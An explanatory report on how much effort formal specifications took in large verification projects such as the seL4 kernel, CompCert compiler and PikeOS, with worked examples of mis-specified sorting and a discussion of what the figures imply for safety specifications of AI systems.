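# The effort and cost of writing formal specifications: evidence from large verification projects and what it implies for AI objectives

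## What a formal specification is and how its cost is counted

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, of what a system must or must not do. Engineers write one so that they can prove things about a system as well as test it, because a proof covers every possible input and not only those somebody thought to try. For a long time such proofs covered only small or idealised programs, but *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) names ten pieces of software with machine-checked proofs, including a commercial C compiler, a file system and the core of an operating system.

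Some researchers would like a proof of the same kind showing that an AI system is safe. Before anyone can attempt one, someone must define "safe" precisely enough to state a theorem about it. Advocates call this written definition a safety specification, and they pair it with a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Nobody can look up how much work writing a safety specification would take, but several large verification projects recorded how much work their own specifications took, and those records are the closest thing to evidence on the question.

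### Specification, implementation and proof

The implementation is the program or device that should satisfy the specification, and the proof shows that it does. Most of the large projects use a theorem prover, which is software, such as Isabelle, Coq (now Rocq) or Lean, that checks mathematical proofs. A person writes the proof as a text called the proof script, and the software rejects any step that does not follow.

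A model checker needs less human labour but can handle only small models, because the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. It explores the reachable states of a finite model and, if a stated property fails, reports a sequence of steps that violates it. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) recalls using such a tool as a student. He described a protocol, stated the properties he wanted, and got back a trace in which the protocol violated them. Either the protocol description or the properties had a bug, but the tool could not determine which.

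Many large proofs establish refinement, which means that a more abstract description allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. One example is the scheduler of seL4, a small operating-system kernel that an Australian team built and verified between 2005 and 2009. As Klein (2009) describes it, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. A second specification narrows this to one algorithm, which goes by priority and takes threads of equal priority in turn. The C code implements that algorithm with pointers and queues. Because each layer may do only what the layer above it permits, much of what the team proves about the short top layer also holds for the code.

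Proving that a system meets its specification requires invariants, which are properties that hold before and after every operation. In a doubly linked list, for example, if one item points forward to a second, the second must point back to the first. Code that inserts an item temporarily breaks this rule, and somebody has to prove that the code always restores it.

Every proof relies on a trusted base, which is everything the proof doesn't check that must be right for the theorem to mean what people take it to mean. For seL4 in 2009, it included the C compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Later work removed the compiler from the trusted base, but the specification has to stay because, as Donaldson points out, a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the theorem statement or in the definitions behind it.

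### Specifying a sort

Sorting a list is a familiar task, so it is a good example of how a specification can go wrong. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post about how operating-systems researchers report their proofs, builds a specification of sorting clause by clause. The obvious first requirement is that the function takes a list A of n integers and returns a list R of the same length, in which no element is smaller than the one before it. A function that ignores A and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 meets this requirement. *Another classic mis-specification*, teaching material from the University of Washington, gives the same example as a loop that writes i into position i.

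Adding a clause that requires every element of R to occur in A makes the counting function fail on most inputs. For the input [1,0,1], however, the specification still allows [0,0,1]. It also allows [1,1,1], so a function that copies the first element into every place would pass.

In a 2009 thread on Frama-C-discuss, a mailing list for users of a verification tool for C programs, one participant suggested also requiring the converse, that every element of A occur somewhere in R. This rules out [1,1,1] but not [0,0,1], which contains the same values as the input but not the same number of each. The participant presented it as a partial specification, in reply to a correspondent whose customer felt a bit overwhelmed by inductive definitions. A customer who cannot read the full specification cannot judge whether it is the right one, but the simpler version he can read accepts some wrong results.

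Only a count settles the matter. The full specification has two conditions:

- R[i] ≤ R[i+1] for every i from 1 to n − 1;
- for every value v, v occurs in R exactly as often as it occurs in A.

The second condition makes R a permutation of A, and *Loop invariants* (2012) calls the same two conditions "sorted" and "perm". The blogger left the counting clause in words, sure that any semi-formal version would come out wrong. If the elements are records, even the full version does not settle which of two records with equal keys comes first. It also assumes that any two elements can be put in order. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language whose compiler uses a language model to write the code. The model has to prove that any two elements can be ordered before the verifier will accept that the sort has a single result.

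A correct sorting program satisfies both the weak and the strong specification, so its code need not change when the specification is strengthened. The specification and the proof do grow, which is why microkerneldude objects to comparing projects by lines of proof per line of code. A team that stopped at the weak specification could have a valid, machine-checked proof of a function that doesn't sort.

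### Drafting, revising and validating

The effort a project reports for its specification may cover quite different kinds of work. *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* (2020) repeats the project team's figure of 233.5 hours for the Tokeneer ID Station, an access-control system for a secure room. That figure combines writing the specification in the Z notation with conducting informal proofs. It helps to distinguish three activities: drafting the specification, revising it while people try to prove things with it, and validating it against what its users wanted.

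Donaldson quotes an old claim by Hall, from an article on the myths of formal methods, that the mathematics for specification is easy and that any practising engineer should know it. Donaldson has found writing specifications harder than that. The two may have different difficulties in mind, since an engineer can learn a notation and still have to work out what the system should do.

Baumann, Beckert and colleagues ran into the second difficulty when they verified core parts of PikeOS, an industrial kernel used in avionics. In *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012), they conclude that specification, not verification, is the real bottleneck for large software. They had plenty of documentation, but it didn't cover every case. For example, the reference manual describes a system call that sets a thread's priority and returns the old one. The kernel can interrupt that call partway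 through, and if another thread changes the priority in the meantime, the call may not return the value a reader of the manual expects. The manual leaves this case out, but a formal specification has to define what happens. The person writing the specification can look at the code to find out, but Baumann and colleagues warn that this risks copying the programmer's mistakes into the text that should expose them.

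People start revising a specification when they start trying to prove the code against it. The PikeOS team wrote down the requirements, added contracts for individual functions (what each function needs from its caller and what it guarantees in return), and then tried to prove each function separately. They had to repeat these steps several times before the text stopped changing. Nobody can tell in advance how much a contract should promise, because promising too much makes the function itself hard to prove, and promising too little blocks the proofs of everything that calls it.

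The seL4 team had the same experience on a larger scale. In *Simulation Modeling of a Large-Scale Formal Verification Process*, Zhang, Klein and colleagues built a computer simulation of the project with separate modules for first defining the abstract specification and for reworking it later, because the two differed in inputs, productivity and staffing. The rework is easy to miss in ordinary accounts because it happens during the proof, and its hours are plausibly counted as proof work.

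Validation means checking that the specification matches what people intended, and no theorem about the implementation establishes this. Klein concedes the cynic's point that proving a program meets its specification shows only that the two have the same bugs. He replies that the specification is easier to inspect because, in the same notation, it is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts. This is a fair point about seL4, but it depends on the abstract specification really being simpler than the program.

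The seL4 developers validate the specification in at least two ways. They test code that they have already proved correct, which the seL4 project calls "testing the specification", since any surprise must then come from a difference between what the developers wrote and what they intended. They have also proved that the specification has certain security properties, for instance that nothing can alter data without authorisation. Such properties are much shorter to state than the specification itself, as Klein and colleagues note, so people can judge them more easily. It is hard to say how much effort this validation took, because Klein's breakdown of the project's effort has entries for the abstract specification, the prototype, its translation, the C code and the proofs, but no separate entry for validation.

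### Why lines and person-years are rough measures

Most projects report size in lines, and the number of lines depends heavily on notation. The seL4 team wrote its detailed design as a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and used software to translate it into Isabelle. The design takes 5,700 lines in Haskell and 13,000 in Isabelle. The difference in size between two specifications also depends on whether it is measured in lines or kilobytes. The 2020 prototype of the Tokeneer specification, written in a different language from the Z original, is about 30 per cent longer than the original in lines and more than twice as long in kilobytes.

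It can also be hard to decide which lines count as specification. In VCC, the tool the PikeOS team used, statements of what the program must do appear in the source code beside hints that only help the prover, with no clear visual distinction between them. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) counts the two separately for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, with contracts in one column and lemmas and other helper code in another. When a project reports only a total, the reader cannot recover the split. A specification may also be short because it is incomplete, as the first attempt to specify sorting was.

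Line counts still have some value as a measure of effort. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) took size and effort data from nine projects around the seL4 verification and found a strong linear relationship between person-weeks and lines of proof script. But Klein and colleagues report that the rate differed significantly depending on whether the researchers measured finished proofs or added up the changes logged along the way. These proofs also came from one group using one prover, so the rate may not hold for others.

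A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year. Published figures for seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years, and they count different things. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives about 25 for design, documentation, implementation and verification together, including new research and new tools. Klein gives 20 for the proof. Of those, 9 went into frameworks, proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, which leaves 11 for seL4 itself. Heiser's slides (2009) list 12 for verifying the kernel and 10 for the frameworks. microkerneldude complains that other researchers still quote the 20 as if it were the effort needed for one kernel. Klein expected a similar proof for a new kernel, using the same method, to take 6.

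The first team to verify a new kind of system has to build tools that the second team can reuse. Anyone who wants to apply a figure from one of these projects to AI therefore has to ask which team's position the AI project would be in. For a world model of any breadth, it looks much more like the first team's.

The time required also depends on the engineer's skill. The makers of the Tokeneer prototype estimate that encoding the existing Z specification and proving 523 conditions about it takes 40 to 120 hours, depending on how well the engineer knows Z, their tool and automated proof. The Dafny study gives no firm figure for the extra time its users spent because that time depends too heavily on their experience.

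## The seL4 kernel: a specification drafted in four months and revised for years

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a single bug in it can corrupt everything else on the machine. seL4 is a small kernel that provides little beyond threads, address spaces, message passing and interrupt delivery. It controls access through capabilities, which are tokens that user programs cannot forge. Each capability carries certain rights over one object. For example, a thread needs a capability for another thread in order to stop it.

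The team recorded its effort in unusual detail and worked under good conditions. The program was small, and its designers had experience with earlier kernels of the same family and worked alongside the people who verified it.

### Three descriptions and two theorems

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The top level, the abstract specification, defines the effect of every user-visible operation. It specifies the kernel's interface exactly, including how programs encode system call arguments in binary and which errors they get back. It describes the kernel's internals using sets, lists, trees and functions, and permits every correct result when there is more than one.

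The executable specification, one level down, describes how the kernel does these things. For instance, the abstract specification uses a tree to record which capabilities derive from which others, while the executable specification uses a doubly linked list and updates its pointers one by one. The designers wrote this level as the Haskell prototype, which they could link to a hardware simulator and test with real user programs. The proof does not depend on the prototype's automatic translation into Isabelle being correct, because the theorems are about the translated text and the C code, not the Haskell original.

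The lowest layer is the C code, which the team wrote by hand from the prototype. The translation of this code into Isabelle does matter, because a mistake in it would make the proof about a different program. The team therefore built a detailed semantics of C, including how structures are laid out in memory and how pointer arithmetic works.

Two theorems connect the levels. The first is that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and the second is that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

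Both proofs use the same method. The team defines a relation R that pairs states of the more detailed system with states of the more abstract one. They must show that if R pairs s with σ and the detailed system can move from s to s′, then the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. A single relation has to work for every system call, fault, interrupt and user program action. The model lets user programs change any memory they can access in any way, so the result covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

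The first theorem is mostly about design. It states that the kernel's algorithms and data structures do only what the abstract specification permits. The second is about coding and was much easier to prove.

### Four person-months out of twenty-three person-years

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) breaks the effort down further. The team counted some items week by week for each contributor and describes the rest as rough, conservative estimates. The main items, in person-months, are as follows.

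| Work | Person-months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 | estimate |
| Haskell prototype, including design and documentation | 24 | estimate |
| Setting up the translation into Isabelle | 3 | estimate |
| C code | 2 | estimate |
| Reusable frameworks, tools and libraries | 108 | estimate |
| Proof of the first refinement | 96 | estimate |
| Proof of the second refinement | 36 | estimate |
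| capDL specification | 7.2 | counted |
| Proof linking capDL to the abstract specification | 17.2 | counted |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 7.4 | counted |
| New scheduler for confidentiality | 1.8 | counted |
| Making the specification deterministic and repairing proofs | 18.5 | counted |
| Confidentiality proofs | 20.4 | counted |

The first seven items are the original project and total about 22.7 person-years. Drafting the abstract specification took 1.5 per cent of that. Excluding the 9 person-years spent on reusable tools, the share is 2.4 per cent, which is the better figure for a team that already has its tools.

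The finished abstract specification has 4,900 lines, or about 1,225 for each month of drafting. The proofs of the two refinements total 165,000 lines and took 11 person-years, or about 1,250 lines per person-month. By this rough measure, a line of specification took about as long as a line of proof, and the specification took less effort because it was much shorter. A monthly rate is easier to defend for proofs, because Staples and colleagues found a linear relationship between effort and length.

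The rate for the specification may also be too high, because it divides the length of the finished text by the time spent on the draft, and the text grew. The team first specified a kernel without interrupts and with a single address space. Charts of the project's version history show two later bursts of growth in the abstract specification, one when the team added interrupts, capability deletion and initialisation, and another when it added page tables. Klein and colleagues do not make clear whether the 4 months include both bursts. If the 4 months leave out either one, the true drafting rate was lower than 1,225 lines a month.

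The 8,700 lines of C code took only 2 person-months to write, but that figure is similarly misleading because the programmers were transcribing a design that had already taken 2 person-years. Most of the thinking about what the kernel should do probably happened during that design work too, which helped whoever was writing the abstract specification.

### How large the specification is against the code

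Klein's remark that the specification is a third of the size of the C code "in the same notation" almost certainly refers to the C code as it appears in Isabelle. Klein and colleagues report that the code is 15,000 lines long once their tool has read it into Isabelle, and the specification's 4,900 lines are 33 per cent of that. Compared with the original 8,700 lines of C, the figure is 56 per cent.

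The same specification gives other ratios when compared with other texts. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* counts 7,500 lines of verified C code, which excludes the start-up code, and the specification is 65 per cent as long. It is 38 per cent as long as the executable specification, which has 13,000 lines in Isabelle. The 33 per cent figure is the best guide to how much simpler the specification is than the program, because it doesn't depend on how compactly C and Isabelle express the same thing. The 56 and 65 per cent figures are more informative about how much text people had to write.

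Whichever ratio one uses, this specification is long for such a small program. It must be long because it gives the outcome of every system call in every state. The sorting function's specification needed only two conditions because the function does only one thing.

### What the proofs did to the specification

The first refinement proof took 8 person-years. During that work, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification, or roughly one for every 16 of its 4,900 lines, and about 200 to the executable specification. Klein and colleagues attribute about half of these changes to bugs in the algorithms or the design. The team made the rest to simplify verification.

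The bugs included missing checks on input from user programs, operations whose side effects broke an invariant partway through, and overly strong assumptions about the system's state. The executable specification also contained a surprising number of typos, although the designers had tested it fairly well by running it.

The second refinement proof took less than 3 person-years and led to 78 more changes across the two specifications. Of these, 44 made the proof easier. The other 34 added implementation limits that users ought to know about, such as the maximum size of address space identifiers. Leaving these limits out was a specification error, which the team found only when it compared the specifications with the C code.

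Not all 300 changes to the abstract specification corrected errors in it. Many were for convenience, and others may only have reflected fixes to bugs in the kernel's design. Klein and colleagues do not divide the bug-related changes between the two specifications, so the number of errors in the abstract one is unknown.

Even so, 4 person-months is a lower bound on the effort that went into the specification, because it leaves out the time spent on these changes. That time is included in the 11 person-years of proof work, and nobody can separate it out. A typical change began when a proof attempt failed. Someone had to work out whether the proof, the specification or the design was at fault, and the verifiers often discussed the remedy with the designers, who could predict its effect on performance. Then someone edited the specification and repaired the proofs that depended on the old wording.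 Only the editing is clearly specification work, and the team had no reason to time it separately.

The specification's total effort depends heavily on the missing figure. The 300 changes would have added about 2 person-months to the original 4 if each took an hour to settle and write, or about 14 if each took a working day. In the second case, the total would be more than four times the published figure.

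The 4 months are an estimate, and possibly a high one. When the researchers later counted the hours for two other parts of the project properly, the totals were 20 and 26 per cent lower than their earlier estimates. The draft may therefore have taken a little less than 4 months, but the uncertainty about the revisions is much larger.

The line between specification and proof is also unclear. The team proved more than 150 invariants, about half of them on each of the two specifications. One of them is that if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread must be waiting for a reply. The team had to discover each invariant, state it exactly and show that every kernel operation preserves it. This took 80 per cent of the effort in the first refinement, or more than 6 person-years. Invariants serve the proof, so it is reasonable to count them as proof work. But they also state exactly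 what must always be true of the system, so the 4-month figure does not include all the work of stating what mattered about seL4.

### A second specification with a larger share

The capDL specification is a useful check because the researchers recorded the hours they spent on it as they worked. capDL is a language for describing which objects in a system hold which capabilities. The team used it to write another description of the kernel, more abstract than the existing abstract specification, then proved that the abstract specification refines it.

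Klein and colleagues report that writing this description took 7.2 person-months and the proof took 17.2. Specification was therefore 30 per cent of the total effort, compared with 1.5 or 2.4 per cent in the original project. It also took longer than the abstract specification reportedly did, even though the description is less detailed and its writers could consult a finished, verified specification of the same system.

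Some of this difference may come from counting effort rather than estimating it. More of it probably comes from the proof, which took much less effort the second time because the tools existed, the team had already proved the invariants, and nobody had to reason about C. The share of a project's effort that goes into specification rises when the proof takes less work.

### Adding security to a verified kernel

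The security properties later proved about the abstract specification needed specifications of their own. The first was integrity, the rule that nothing can alter data without authorisation. *seL4 enforces integrity* (Sewell et al., 2011) pairs it with authority confinement, the rule that authority doesn't spread to new subjects without explicit authority to pass it on. Stating this precisely requires a policy graph. Each node is a subject, such as a group of threads and their memory, and each labelled arrow is a kind of authority that one subject has over another. If the only arrow from S2 to S1 is "read", the theorem guarantees that nothing in S1 changes while S2 runs, whatever system calls S2 makes.

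Refinement carries this kind of property down to the code, so the researchers only had to reason about the abstract specification. Defining the policy and proving both properties took 7.4 person-months. They estimate that working directly on the C code would have taken ten times as long.

Confidentiality was harder. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in another paper called *seL4* (2013), divide a system into partitions and ask what one partition can learn about another. For a partition p, write s ∼p t when everything p is able to observe is the same in states s and t. Let sources(n, s, p) be the set of partitions that the policy allows to influence p over the next n steps from s. Their property, nonleakage, is then:

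- for every n, every partition p and all reachable states s and t, if s ∼q t for every q in sources(n, s, p) and also for the scheduler, then s′ ∼p t′ for all states s′ and t′ that the system can reach from s and t in n steps.

One can think of t as the same system as s with different secrets. If p observes the same things afterwards in both cases, no information about the secrets can have reached it.

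This definition conflicts with the way the team had written the abstract specification. If s and t are the same state, the condition after "if" is automatically true, and nonleakage requires every state the system can reach in n steps to look the same to p. The property is therefore false if the specification permits two results that p can tell apart. This strictness is justified because an implementation that is free to choose between two results could base its choice on a secret.

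The abstract specification had stayed simple by leaving some choices open, but the researchers now had to remove that freedom wherever users could see its effects. They found several places where the kernel's visible behavior depended on data that the abstract specification didn't mention, and they made the specification more concrete until it determined the result. They also replaced the old scheduler, which could pick any ready thread, with one that divides time between partitions on a fixed timetable. Each change to the specification invalidated parts of the earlier proofs, which the researchers had to repair.

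In the 2014 count, making the specification deterministic and repairing the proofs took 18.5 person-months, more than four times the effort of the original draft, even though the team had already proved that the kernel satisfied the specification. Murray and colleagues give the revised specification's length as 4,970 lines, compared with 4,900 in 2009. The two counts may follow slightly different rules, but counting lines would clearly have missed nearly all of the work. The scheduler and the confidentiality proofs brought the total to 40.7 person-months.

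The proof also exposed an unnoticed problem in behaviour that the abstract specification had described correctly for years. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears. If two partitions hold capabilities for the same object, one can delete its own, see whether the object disappears too, and so learn whether the other has already deleted its capability. Murray and colleagues report that some of these channels surprised even people who had worked on the kernel for years.

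The seL4 confidentiality theorem requires whoever sets up the system to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, in a place no partition can reach, so that a partition can never delete the last one. The seL4 team added this condition instead of changing how deletion works. The theorem also requires all interrupts except the timer to be off. It ignores timing, so a partition might still learn something from how long an operation takes. These conditions are part of the specification for anyone who relies on the theorem, because the guarantee doesn't hold without them.

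### The price of changing one's mind

Changes to the kernel itself also show how much work late revision takes. Local optimisations that don't change the kernel's visible behaviour take the least. Klein and colleagues report that one person took 2 or 3 days to verify an optimisation that had taken about a day to write. Adding a system call that runs a fixed sequence of existing calls took a day to design and implement and less than a week to verify.

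Large new features took far more work. When the team extended the first version of the kernel with interrupts, page tables and address spaces, they modified about 12 per cent of the Haskell code and added another 37 per cent. Verifying the result took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the time they had spent on verification up to then. The existing invariants needed only small adjustments, but the new features introduced new invariants, and the team had to prove that every kernel operation preserved them.

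After the team finished the first refinement proof, the designers added reply capabilities to speed up calls between programs. When one thread calls another and waits for an answer, the kernel creates a capability that lets the receiver reply once, then deletes it immediately after use. The change affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but re-verifying the kernel took about 1 person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort.

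Creating and deleting capabilities is safe only under many conditions. The kernel had previously done both in a few carefully controlled places, but now it did them in the middle of message passing. The team had to prove the conditions again for many new paths through the code, and some of the conditions turned out to be false there. The team then had to write special-case proofs or alter invariants, and each altered invariant needed a new proof for the whole kernel.

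The effort a change required therefore depended much more on how many existing invariants relied on the thing that changed than on how many lines were affected. The same should hold for corrections to a specification, so an error in a basic concept that is discovered after the proof would take a lot of work to fix, even if the correction is only a few words long.

### Faults in what the proof assumes

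A verified kernel can also fail because one of the assumptions behind the theorem is false. C can't express some of what a kernel does to the hardware, such as clearing a cache, so the 2009 model includes sixteen machine functions. In the model, these functions can change the hardware's state but not the C program's memory. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, a plain-language guide to the theorem, warns that this is true only if the kernel uses the functions correctly, and the proof doesn't check that it does.

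The release notes for version 16.0.0 of the kernel, dated 22 July 2026, describe a bug in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm processors (seL4, 2026). A program could map a block of memory into its address space, remove the mapping indirectly, and keep a capability that still referred to it. If the program then asked the kernel to perform cache maintenance on that memory, the kernel did so without checking whether the mapping still existed. The hardware raised a fault while the kernel was running, and the whole system crashed.

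The developers rate the fault as critical. It affected every earlier version of the kernel on these processors, including the verified configurations, except where the kernel ran in hypervisor mode. To exploit it, an attacker needed the authority to map and unmap memory in a particular order. Two common frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give their components that authority directly, but a component that holds unallocated memory can create threads that have it.

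The 2009 paper ruled out kernel crashes as long as its assumptions held, so the fault does not contradict the theorem. The model could not represent a cache operation that fails. No one could have found the problem by reading only the abstract specification, because the missing condition belonged in the hardware description.

The same release fixes a second fault of this kind. When an Arm processor runs seL4 in hypervisor mode, the kernel hosts other operating systems and has to save and restore their registers when switching between them. It failed to do this properly for the register PAR_EL1, so one guest system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The verified configurations had this fault too, because the proof assumes that the switching code is correct. In 2013, Murray and colleagues had described almost the same situation as a hypothetical example, in which someone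 moves the kernel to a processor with additional registers and forgets to clear them when switching partitions, and the proof still holds.

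## CompCert and Arm: formal descriptions of a programming language and a processor

The two seL4 faults fixed in July 2026 both came from an incomplete description of the hardware. Every proof about running software relies on a description of the processor, and usually on one of the programming language too. Such a description, called a semantics, formally defines what a processor's instructions or a language's programs do. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and proved correct in Coq, needs both kinds. Arm, which designs the processors in most mobile phones, turned the reference manual for its own designs into a specification that a computer can run.

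### A short theorem about two long descriptions

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and its specification fits in one sentence: the compiled program must behave as the source program prescribes. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, makes this exact by defining a program's observable behaviour. A behaviour consists of the system calls the program makes and the way it ends, which may be by terminating, running forever or "going wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array. Write S ⇓ B when program S executes with behaviour B. The theorem is then:

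- for every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B other than going wrong, if the compiler turns S into C and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B.

Leroy's theorem covers only source programs that do not go wrong. Requiring the source program S and the compiled program C to behave identically in every case would be too strict, because an optimising compiler may delete a division by zero whose result is never used. C then runs normally although S goes wrong. For the programs the theorem covers, it is enough to prove that C has the behaviour of S, because Leroy's source and target languages are deterministic and C therefore has exactly one behaviour for given inputs.

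The theorem also lets the compiler stop with an error message. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, much as the counting function satisfied the first attempt at specifying a sort. He relies on ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

The statement can be this short because the source program already specifies most of what the compiled program must do. Leroy shows that if S meets a requirement on its observable behaviour, C meets it too, so the compiler can be specified without knowing whether S controls an aircraft or sorts a list. But the specification must still define S ⇓ B for every program in the source language, and C ⇓ B for every program in the assembly language of the target processor, which at first was the PowerPC.

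The source language, Clight, is a large subset of C. The C standard deliberately leaves many things open, and Clight's semantics has to settle them. It fixes the sizes of data types, the result of signed arithmetic overflow and the order of evaluation within an expression. It treats other undefined operations, such as following a null pointer, as going wrong. It describes memory as a collection of separate blocks, and a pointer as the name of a block and an offset into it.

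### What Leroy's figures count

The Coq text is 42,000 lines long, excluding comments and blank lines, and Leroy estimates that the work took about 3 person-years. The compiler's own algorithms take up 14 per cent of the lines (about 5,900), the semantics of the languages 10 per cent (about 4,200) and the proof 76 per cent (about 31,900). Leroy wrote the compiler in Coq too, so all the lines are in the same notation. The semantics is about 70 per cent as long as the compiler, while the corresponding figure for seL4 was 33 per cent.

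Users do not have to trust most of the semantics, however. CompCert translates in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages, each with its own semantics of 300 to 600 lines. The final theorem combines the theorems about the separate passes and is stated only in terms of Clight and PowerPC assembly, so a mistake in an intermediate language's semantics could obstruct the proof but could not make the final theorem misleading. To know what the theorem means, a reader needs the 1,100 lines for Clight, the PowerPC description (whose length Leroy does not give separately), and the definitions of machine arithmetic and memory that both use. Those shared definitions are part of a further 10,000 or so lines of common infrastructure.

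Leroy doesn't say how the 3 person-years were divided between these parts. If every line took the same time, the semantics would have taken a little under 4 person-months. This estimate can't be checked, and the assumption behind it is doubtful, because deciding what a C expression means is different work from proving something about it in Coq.

All these figures describe an early version of the compiler, which produced code only for the PowerPC and could not handle C's `goto` statement. The article appeared in July 2009, and CompCert's release history lists full support for `goto` in version 1.5, released in August 2009, so the figures must refer to an earlier version. The developers have since added side effects inside expressions, a full formal account of floating-point arithmetic, 64-bit integers, a verified parser and support for three more processor families, and they released version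 3.17 in February 2026. Each addition needed more semantics, more proof or both. A total for a recent version therefore covers a much larger compiler, and it makes no sense to combine it with the 3 person-years.

The release history also records corrections to the semantics. In C, a program may form a pointer to the position just past the end of an array but may not read through that pointer. In March 2013, five years after the first public release, CompCert's developers changed their definition of these pointers to match the standard. In 2015 they modelled comparisons with the null pointer more carefully. The proofs were valid before these changes, but they applied to a language slightly different from the one the standard defines.

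### Random programs against a verified compiler

Leroy listed what users of CompCert still had to trust: the two semantics, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn the Coq text into a running program, and Coq itself. He thought the semantics were perhaps the most delicate. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports a demanding test of the compiler that provides evidence about most of these items.

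Yang and colleagues' tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler was probably at fault. The method works only if the C standard gives every test program a single meaning, so the programs must avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard and must not depend on any of the 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves to the compiler. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

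CompCert was among them. One test function checked whether −1 was less than or equal to the result of a logical "and", which is always 0 or 1. The comparison is true for every input, but CompCert 1.6 for the PowerPC generated code that evaluated it as false. This bug and five like it were in a part of the compiler that the theorem did not cover, which prepares C source text for the verified passes. Partly because of these reports, Leroy extended the verified part to include C's rules for converting between types of integer. This made the specification longer, because a proof about those conversions needs a formal definition of them.

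Two other bugs came from the description of the processor. When a function starts, it reserves space on the stack by subtracting a number from a register. The PowerPC instruction for this stores the number in 16 bits, which allows values down to −32,768. For functions with a lot of local data, CompCert generated the instruction with −44,432. The PowerPC semantics didn't limit the number's size, so the instruction counted as valid in the proof. The developers had relied on the assembler, which turns the instructions into binary code, to reject values that did not fit. It did, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

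Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimisation passes of every compiler they tested except CompCert. They tested a development version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and by early 2011 had not found a case where it generated wrong code. This is strong evidence that the verified passes are correct, but weaker evidence that CompCert's formal semantics of C is. At the time, Csmith could not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamically allocated memory. It also avoided undefined behaviour, so it could not reveal whether CompCert's semantics correctly separates defined from undefined programs.

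### Where the later faults were

A decade later, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed the faults found in CompCert and in two research versions derived from it. None was in a verified part, and most were in the last stage, which expands the compiler's internal instructions into real ones and prints them as text. Coq itself has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that led CompCert to generate wrong code.

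Some of these were ordinary slips. CompCert printed certain rarely used multiply-and-add instructions with their arguments in the wrong order, and one of the derived versions printed "nand" as "and". A more serious mistake affected the operation that copies a block of memory. On four families of processor, the code that expands this operation incorrectly checked whether two of its registers were the same, and the compiler produced a wrong program without warning.

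Others were specification errors in the strict sense. For each internal instruction, the Coq text lists the registers that its expansion overwrites, but an unverified program in another language performs the expansion, and people have to keep the two consistent by hand. Developers found that lists for three processor families left out registers, in some cases the one that holds a function's return address. No user's program went wrong, because CompCert happened not to keep lasting values in those registers. But many compilers save time by not storing the return address in functions that call no others. If someone had added this optimisation for 64-bit Arm or RISC-V processors, Coq would have accepted the proof and CompCert would have generated wrong code.

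A subtler case arose in the version for the KVX, a processor with a special load instruction that returns 0 for an invalid address instead of raising a fault. The developers copied this rule from the processor's documentation into their semantics. The documentation was correct, but "invalid" has a different meaning in CompCert. The processor checks validity by whole pages of memory, whereas in CompCert any address outside the program's own blocks is invalid. A load from just past the end of a block could therefore return whatever was stored there, although the semantics specified 0.

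Monniaux and Boulmé found that CompCert diverged from the C standard in only a few minor ways. In one case, a program declares a local array `t` of four bytes and uses the size of `t` later on the same line. CompCert gave the size as 3, because it looked up a global array with the same name. The semantics also assumes that memory allocation always succeeds, so a verified optimisation could in theory delete a program's check for running out of memory, though they know of none that does.

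Two correct-looking descriptions of C can also disagree. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, on why his team did not compile the kernel with CompCert. The seL4 proofs use a semantics of C written in Isabelle, CompCert's proof uses one written in Coq, and nobody could be certain that their assumptions were the same. Heiser preferred to compile the kernel with GCC and check the resulting binary against the Isabelle semantics.

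### Eighteen years from first release to aviation credit

A regulator does not have to accept a finished proof. In March 2026, CompCert's website announced that the compiler had been qualified for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation, an on-board computer for the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional aircraft. This was the first time anyone could claim credit towards certifying critical avionics software for using a particular compiler. The announcement came 18 years after CompCert's first public release in March 2008.

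Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers normally have to test the compiled program even if they have verified its source code. According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation (MFC_NG)* (2026), formal verification of the source code can now replace some of these tests. AbsInt sells CompCert, so it has an interest in making the savings look large. But the claim closely matches CompCert's correctness theorem, which establishes that properties of the source program carry over to the compiled one.

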